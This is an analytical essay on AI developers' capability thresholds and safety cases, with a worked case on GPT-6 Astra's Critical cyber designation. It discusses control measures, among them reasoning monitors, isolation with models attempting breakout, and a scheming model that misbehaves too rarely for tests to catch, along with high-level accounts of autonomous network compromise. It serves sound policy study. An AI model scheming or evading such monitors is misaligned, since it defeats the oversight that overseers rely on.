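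Each step depends on assumptions that later readers need but may not see. The acceptable success rate depends on the number of attackers, which the phrase "5% of its attempts" leaves out. With 200 groups instead of 20, the rate would be 0.5%. A developer who released the model's weights might multiply the number of attackers without appearing to cross any threshold. The 10% cut-off also depends on the range, the scaffold and the token budget, so it may be wrong as soon as testers change one of them.

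In practice, companies mostly skip the risk threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't give an acceptable probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the European Union's code of practice and a Californian law, covers much smaller harms, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Yet the top tiers for cyber and biology in this framework have almost the same wording as the Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from the harms, the smaller harms would presumably have led to lower thresholds. The company seems instead to have asked experts directly which abilities would be alarming.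 That is defensible when nobody knows how many attackers there are, but it means no one can check the thresholds against a stated level of risk.

OpenAI sets cut-offs in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", for the automated tests it runs on every model its framework covers. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. If the model reaches them, the group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI points out that some of its tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish it, which is true of easy tests in general.

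### Asking experts to connect scores with risk

One way to translate a model's test score into a risk is to ask experts for estimates. They go through a specific attack step by step and estimate how much more likely each step becomes if a model achieves a certain score. Multiplying the estimates gives a figure for the entire attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters made a simpler estimate of this kind when they linked a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

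A doubling is hard to use without a baseline. If the chance of such an outbreak is 0.1% a year, the model adds 0.1 percentage points, but if the chance is 2%, it adds 2 points. Experts disagree about the baseline too, and there are few past cases to check their estimates against.

The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. Experts misjudged the results of both Hong and colleagues' trial and Kirgis and colleagues' study. Multiplying estimates compounds errors like these. An expert who overestimates each of five steps by a factor of 1.5 will overestimate their product by a factor of about 7.6.

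Expert estimates are more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute risk. If the same people use the same method for two models, many of their errors will affect both figures equally. Making the estimates can also show which assumption affects the result most, which helps testers decide what to measure next. At present, the estimates seem too unreliable for a regulator to use them to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk.

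### What the rules say

OpenAI rates a capability High if it greatly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with basic technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a threat from start to finish without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment.

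OpenAI measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. This fixed baseline keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed, but a trial that followed the definition exactly would need a control group limited to the internet as it was in 2021.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes its capability thresholds in recommendations about what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low.

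Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests. The company sets an alert level below the capability it is worried about, and a model that reaches that level gets a closer assessment while there is still time to prepare safeguards. The faster scores rise between tests, the lower the alert level has to be. A DeepMind researcher reported gains of 20% from a few months of progress and 30% from elicitation. If those gains were relative rather than percentage points, together they would multiply a score by 1.56, so the alert level could be no higher than about 64% of the score considered dangerous.

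The European code covers more risks than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. To comply with the code, OpenAI also assesses harmful manipulation, which it had dropped from its framework, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. But it has set no tiers for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. For each model it deploys, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

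OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, but it has described new practices that the rewrite will probably include, such as staged safety reviews.

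### Thresholds that depend on an observed effect

Benchmarks can't easily measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so Anthropic defined this threshold by the speedup itself. A model crosses it when AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, because readers had noticed that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of improvement is probably harder, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power and experiments.

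An observed effect is more convincing than a proxy task, but it arrives later. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in two ways. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, such as four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm from the lagging indicator that the threshold had been crossed.

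Anthropic avoided the delay by relying on a forecast. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met its AI research threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published the day before the filing had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall direction.

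Acting on a forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, which is the purpose of a threshold for something that could accelerate quickly. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they could check a measured doubling. Anthropic could make its forecast easier to assess by publishing how fast it expects capabilities to improve over the next year and later comparing that with what happened.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

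The rules differ in how they handle an unclear result.

| Rule | Response to an unclear result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. |
| OpenAI's rules for the European code | OpenAI applies a safety margin, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. |
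| Anthropic's policy | For AI research, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected models, while uncertain about the current one. |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model that reaches the alert level gets a closer assessment. |

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, because a test score is only a lower bound on ability. A developer that uses the phrase must have in mind some probability below which it would treat the capability as ruled out. OpenAI did not state that probability when it announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

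A developer can choose the probability above which to apply safeguards by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose missing a dangerous capability would cause 20 times as much loss as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the model has the capability. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, going without safeguards has an expected loss of 20p. Applying them has an expected loss of 1 − p, because they are wasted only if the capability is absent. The developer should apply them when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%).

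Now suppose that experts put the probability at 30% before testing. A model with the capability would fail the test 20% of the time, perhaps because of poor elicitation, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. The model fails. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 8.3%

The failed test has reduced the probability by almost three-quarters, but the developer should still apply the safeguards. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 1.7 without the safeguards and 0.9 with them.

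The answer depends on numbers that people can reasonably dispute:

| Change to the example | Probability after testing | Level at which to act | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Experts start at 15% | 3.6% | 4.8% | No |
| A miss costs only 5 times a false alarm | 8.3% | 16.7% | No |
| The model also fails a second, independent test that is equally good | 1.9% | 4.8% | No |
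| The second test shares the first one's flaws, so a capable model that failed the first fails it 80% of the time | 7.1% | 4.8% | Yes |

The last two rows show why developers should vary their tests rather than just repeat them. If poor elicitation caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second as well. A test with better tools, or by a different team, would reduce the probability more than another test of the same kind.

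A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could choose a low starting probability, so it should write down its numbers before it sees the results. The cost ratio is especially open to bias because a false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss could harm people who have never used the model. A developer that counted only its own losses would set the ratio too low.

The calculation also assumes that safeguards prevent the harm completely. If they prevented only half of it, the developer would save 10 units instead of 20, and the level for acting would rise from 1/21 to 1/11, or about 9%. At 8.3%, these safeguards would no longer be worth using. The developer would then need better safeguards, or should delay, because the model would be no safer to release without them.

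### From inability to safeguards

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, the simplest kind is an inability argument:

1. To cause the harm, someone would need the model to have a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would pass these tests.
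3. This model failed them, although the testers made a serious effort to draw out what it could do.
4. The model therefore can't cause the harm, whoever uses it and whatever it is inclined to do.

This argument is very attractive because, if a model can't help with a weapon, the developer doesn't need to show that the model's refusals work or that thieves can't steal its weights. AI companies relied on this reasoning for years. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

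When models pass the tests, the third step is false. If the tests were easy, the developer can replace them with harder ones and try the argument again. But this has become difficult in cyber, where models have solved the hardest tasks AISI had built. A developer might still use an inability argument to show something narrower, such as that its model can't carry out one essential step of a biological attack, even though it answers most written questions correctly.

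Otherwise, the developer has to argue from safeguards, admitting that the model could help cause the harm and showing that people or systems would stop it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can address malicious users by arguing that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring catches people before they do too much damage, or that only people it trusts have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that oversight catches what the model does, or that the model is denied the access it would need. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI is supposed to name a safeguard, choose a way to measure how well it works, and set a pass mark.

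Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the total protection is easy to overestimate. If one attacker in 10 gets past each of three safeguards, and the failures are independent, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the attackers who get past the first safeguard are skilled enough to get past the others, one in 10 still gets past all three. Testers can find out which rate is closer to the real one by attacking the combined system instead of each safeguard separately.

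Arguments about a model's behavior are even harder to make. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that behavioral tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take harmful actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. For example, a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 97% chance of behaving well in all 300 test runs, yet would misbehave about 100 times in a million real tasks.

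OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because models develop unexpected abilities at each new level, which makes them harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors.

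By November, OpenAI was using different safety arguments at different stages. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation. As a model gets wider access, the argument depends more on its alignment. The company concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolation alone was not enough, so it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

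But monitoring depends partly on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. InfoCom reported that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. An argument from safeguards may therefore weaken as models improve, as the inability argument did, and developers will have to keep testing the safeguards against each new model.

### Criticisms of the current rules

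The critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework argues that its High biology threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a model helped an extra 2% of novices to succeed, readers could disagree about whether this was a meaningful increase, and no trial could settle the disagreement. The critique also objects that the High cyber threshold requires "automating" attacks or the discovery of flaws, when a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated anything.

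OpenAI can defend its reliance on judgment by pointing to its decision on Astra in August, when it acted before it had proof. But stating even a rough success rate would rule out some interpretations of the threshold and still leave room for judgment.

Another complaint in the critique is that OpenAI had no safety margin for abilities that testers might have missed. This objection is weaker now because the rules OpenAI wrote for the European code include safety margins, although the company still doesn't publish their size.

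Many people also object that developers judge their own models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares this with nuclear facilities, which the US government sorts into hazard categories with required protections for each. It would give government agencies six months to create a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

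Developers should help with testing because they know their models best and an official scale could be out of date soon after publication, but these reasons don't justify letting them make the final decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for regulators to have the power to block both releases and internal use.

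Companies have also revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy with a third version, citing what it had learned about the old one's benefits and shortcomings. Encode's Nathan Calvin criticized the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were low enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, such as strictly filtering biology questions and delaying the release of Mythos.

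Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but a rule is supposed to make this predictable. Revising thresholds is reasonable in itself, since people wrote the early ones before they had seen a model come close to crossing them. To show that a revision isn't just a way to avoid a halt, a company could first announce whether its current models cross the old threshold, then explain what the new wording changes.

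OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has done so and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not prevent one, because two companies could each lower their standards in response to others.

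Outside checks are more common than they were, but still depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's original framework promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations. The 2025 version provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The critique argues that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise, and calls the new version weaker but more honest. AISI, METR and Irregular have all tested OpenAI's models since then. Outsiders can use their published results to question a company's decision, but none of the three can overrule it.

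### A common limit based on predicting text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

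log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Lower scores are better. The table converts some scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms. The OpenAI figures come from The Vanguard USA (2026), and the Microsoft figure comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
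|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The level at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Perplexity avoids some of the problems with capability tests. Developers can measure it before they have finished a model, without a scaffold or the model's cooperation, and it has no fixed pass mark for models to saturate. But a limit on perplexity is a test cut-off that isn't tied to a capability threshold. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so we can't tell what a model that scores 0.70 will be able to do.

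Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. Mint's *Explained* lists it along with three others. One is that scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different training data and test texts. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it use the same test texts and both models divide text into tokens the same way. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which would correct for differences in how models divide text. Companies would still need a shared set of texts.

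Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason in steps. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress, and it would also encourage companies to look for gains that perplexity doesn't detect.

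The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger jumps in intelligence near the floor, which would make it hard to decide how far apart to set the limits.

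Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, because the test texts come from the company's private code. Pachocki's proposal sets neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

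Altman and Brockman's later proposal added some detail. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, and would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity looks more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding what is safe. A company could pause training when a model reached an agreed perplexity score, then run its capability and monitoring tests before continuing. It would also need to repeat those tests after any major change to how it trains or runs its models, to catch models that improve without a better score.

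## A worked case, the Critical cyber designation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI made the decision itself, but outsiders can check part of the reasoning because OpenAI described some of its evidence, Irregular tested the model on real products, and AISI later ran the model on AISI's hardest cyber range.

To be designated Critical, a model must meet at least one of two conditions. The zero-day condition requires it to produce exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. The novel-attack condition requires it to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

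### August: precautions before proof

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and it was still benchmarking the model. The company began moving work with Astra into isolated environments with restricted tools and network access, and added protection for the model's weights. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, and could call in a security team.

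Astra had no customers yet, so wrongly designating it Critical would mainly have taken staff time and caused delay. Missing a Critical capability could do much more harm, so even a modest probability that Astra was Critical justified the precautions.

OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says it had put new safety and security requirements in place first, though the company itself judged whether they were adequate.

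### September: two hardened products

The case for the designation on 1 September combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. The benchmarks included ExploitBench, but the zero-day condition requires a model to find new flaws, and a model can do well on ExploitBench without finding any.

The expert-led work provides more direct evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox, which is supposed to confine a web page's code, and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full administrative control.

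These results are impressive because Astra completed the whole chain in both cases. They also bear on the July 2026 dispute over whether "all severity levels" requires something like kernel control. Root access isn't quite the same as kernel control, but it is severe by most standards.

The announcement omits how many products the experts tried, though OpenAI could have given the number without naming the products. Whatever that number was, two successes would not clearly count as "many."

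It is also unclear how much the experts helped. The formal threshold requires success "without human intervention", but the wording in the announcement's plain-language summary is "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for occasional guidance. A record of what the experts typed would show whether these results meet the formal wording.

OpenAI concluded that the evidence as a whole put Astra over the threshold, but did not say which condition the model had met. The browser and operating-system results mostly support the zero-day condition. Neither involved attacking an organisation, which would require the model to choose its own targets and find its way through a network.

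### Irregular's test on current products

Irregular tested Astra on more targets than OpenAI described. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, sorted by how hard Irregular expects them to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

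Not all of Astra's 86 successes involved zero-days, because a model can solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup. But Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in the latest release of a widely used database, let an attacker who could reach the database over the network run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. The database flaw is far more serious than the phone flaw, so the two give some evidence about the range of severity that the threshold mentions.

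Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, which is another reason not to infer much from the Elite label. There were also probably at most about 30 Elite challenges, because Sol solved 34 challenges at rates of 14% to 17% on the lower three levels, which implies roughly 200 challenges on those levels. If Astra failed 30 similar challenges, its true success rate on them could still be nearly 10%.

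Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It added that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Does "hardened" mean "fully hardened"?

Irregular's statement and OpenAI's claim that Astra beat a hardened browser and operating system can both be true, because Irregular was describing its own targets, which did not include those two. OpenAI's experts may also have given the model more time, better tools or more guidance.

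The browser results depend on the test setup. In Irregular's test, Astra took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the content sandbox, so the exploit would not have fully compromised the browser as people normally run it. OpenAI says that Astra did escape the sandbox in OpenAI's own test. Irregular could rerun its challenge with the sandbox on to see whether Astra can escape it without OpenAI's experts.

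The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular refers to "fully hardened" targets, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires only "hardened" ones, and neither organisation lists the controls its term requires. If "hardened" in the Critical threshold means a current product with its normal strong protections, some of Irregular's successes probably count towards the threshold. If it means a target with every available protection, Irregular's results are evidence against the zero-day condition being met, and OpenAI's case depends mostly on two products.

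The less demanding interpretation seems more sensible, because a threshold that required a model to beat the best-protected systems in the world would trigger safeguards only after the model could already break into most others. Even on this interpretation, the evidence for "many" comes mainly from Irregular, while the evidence for strong protections comes mainly from OpenAI's experts. The evidence would be more convincing if, in a single test, Astra beat many products that independent reviewers had agreed in advance were hardened.

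Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment and praised the depth of testing it allowed. This access improved the test but made Irregular a less than fully independent check. The remark about fully hardened targets is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's designation. This suggests that Irregular reached its own conclusions, but the remark also makes Astra look less dangerous, so OpenAI had little reason to object to it.

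### December: AISI's Zero Energy

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, three months after the designation. OpenAI did not use them in its decision, but they are a useful check on it, especially on the novel-attack condition, for which OpenAI had described less evidence.

AISI built the Zero Energy range with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection monitors the machines for malicious activity.

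In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI says the network was threat-modelled, meaning that its designers considered how someone might attack it, and went through a security design review. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, but the designers could have left an easy one by accident. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. It found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary.

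Some press coverage confused this range with an easier one. Mathur, for example, called Zero Energy "small, weakly defended", which is how AISI describes The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route.

The models started with a standard set of hacking tools and no passwords. To succeed, they had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI told them the objective but gave no hints.

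GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If Sol also had 12 runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 22%, but the gap between it and the newer models would be far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster, taking a median of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 for the older Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token limit from its expert puzzles, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have failed.

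AISI was struck by the models' methods as well as their success rates. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy and its much lower FrontierCyber score fit OpenAI's High rating better than the Critical rating that several outside experts argued for in July, after the Hugging Face attack. But the attack also involved a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI says was not Astra, and Sol's scores are not evidence of that model's capabilities.

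### Which way the limits point

Zero Energy differs from a real attack in several ways, and most of them made the models' task easier.

| Limit of the test | Easier or harder than a real attack? | Effect on the case for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Easier than with the public product, the same as with stolen weights | None, because the threshold concerns capability |
| Nobody responding to alarms | Easier | Weakens it if a hardened target must have defenders |
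| Some Windows protections off | Easier | Weakens it, because the network was less hardened |
| No updates from September 2026 or later | Slightly easier than a fully updated network | Weakens it a little |
| Unintended start inside the network | Easier | Weakens the claim of an end-to-end attack |
| A single, narrow goal | Easier than stealing data or causing damage | Weakens the claim of an end-to-end attack |
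| A small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Either | Unclear |
| No internet access | Harder | Strengthens it |
| No human help | Harder than for a skilled team using the model | None, because the threshold rules out human help |

The starting position is probably the most serious problem for the novel-attack condition. AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and break into its external machines first, but a misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside and reach protected systems directly. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed the mistake.

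All 23 successes took place on a network that the misconfigured router had made less secure than the one the NCSC had reviewed. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and exploiting such mistakes is part of hacking, so the successes can still fairly be credited to the models' skill. AISI says the models in effect began from "assumed compromise", as if someone had already got them into the network, although they still had no passwords. The Last Ones also starts the attacker inside, so comparing the two ranges is still reasonable. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

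The missing Windows protections may also have made the range easier to attack. AISI turned off Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal passwords from a machine's memory, because it didn't work well on a range made of virtual machines. Attackers often use stolen passwords to move from one machine to the next, so turning it off may have opened routes that a well-run company would have closed. AISI could check the logs to see how many successful runs depended on such a route.

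The lack of defenders matters most for real companies. Endpoint protection was running, but neither people nor an AI system responded to what it detected. Irregular's results give some reason to think a response would have helped. Astra scored 52% on its short tests of evasion and Sol scored 51%, although Astra was well ahead on most of Irregular's other tests. Astra seems to be much better than Sol at breaking into systems but no better at avoiding detection.

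Speed could partly compensate for this. If GPT-6.2 Astra began an attack at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took its median time, it would finish around 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. GPT-6 Astra would finish soon after midday on Sunday. A company whose security staff work only on weekdays might not look at the alarms until Monday.

The conditions that made the test harder matter less for the two Astra models, because both succeeded in every completed run. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve results. On Zero Energy, these changes could make Astra's attacks faster or cheaper but could hardly raise its success rate. They might matter a lot for Sol, whose failures don't show what it could do with more help.

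The safeguards affect who could use these abilities. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and that classifiers and monitoring provide further protection. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter limits and that users needed separate verification for its cyber functions. Zero Energy therefore shows what an attacker with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak could do, rather than an ordinary customer.

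### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI concluded that, without human help, both models can break into a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. It treats this as a minimum and expects the models can do more. It also pointed out that a real attacker would have to get past the safeguards, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

The NCSC was similarly cautious about the test. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as writing that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". But he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. Both can be true because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

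Haigh's post for the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), mainly advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix flaws in internet-exposed systems within hours, and disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. He acknowledges that this advice is not new, only more urgent. He also expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. Anyone could then run such a model without OpenAI's safeguards.

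This advice would be sensible even if Astra did not meet OpenAI's threshold. The NCSC needs to know only that models can probably break into ordinary organisations, whereas OpenAI's threshold requires success against hardened ones. A test result can therefore be strong enough to justify one decision without settling another.

### Phrase by phrase

CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* presents the models' behaviour on Zero Energy as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. This seems right for the novel-attack condition, though the unintended starting position means nobody has shown a complete attack from outside. In September, the case was stronger for the zero-day condition, provided that "hardened" means well protected and "many" doesn't mean hundreds.

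The evidence did not prove either condition on its strictest reading. OpenAI was still right to make the designation, because the capability was likely by then and wrongly denying it would have had serious consequences. The table lists the evidence for each phrase, including what AISI added in December.

| Phrase in the threshold | Evidence | What remains untested or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-day condition** | | |
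| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser, an operating system, a database and a phone | Outsiders can't check the flaws until the makers fix them and the details come out |
| "of all severity levels" | Results ranging from altered text messages to full control of an operating system | Nobody has published a grading scale or a test that covers every grade |
| "in many" | 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges | How many successes involved zero-days in hardened products, and how many would be enough |
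| "hardened" | OpenAI's two products | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and there is no agreed list of controls |
| "real-world critical systems" | Current products, including a widely used database | Software that runs power or water plants, and the live networks around it |
| "without human intervention" | The Zero Energy runs had no human help, but they tested an attack on a network | How much OpenAI's experts guided the model in the browser and operating-system work |
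| **Novel-attack condition** | | |
| "devise and execute end-to-end" | Astra got from inside Zero Energy to the administrator's password in every completed run | Breaking in from outside, and stealing data or causing damage afterwards |
| "novel strategies" | Experiments and purpose-built tools that AISI had not seen on earlier ranges | Whether experts would consider the attacks new compared with those already known |
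| "against hardened targets" | A network with strong controls and a design that the NCSC had reviewed | The same network with defenders, all its protections and a correctly configured router |
| "only a high level desired goal" | One objective, with no hints | A vaguer goal, since AISI named the account whose password the models had to recover |
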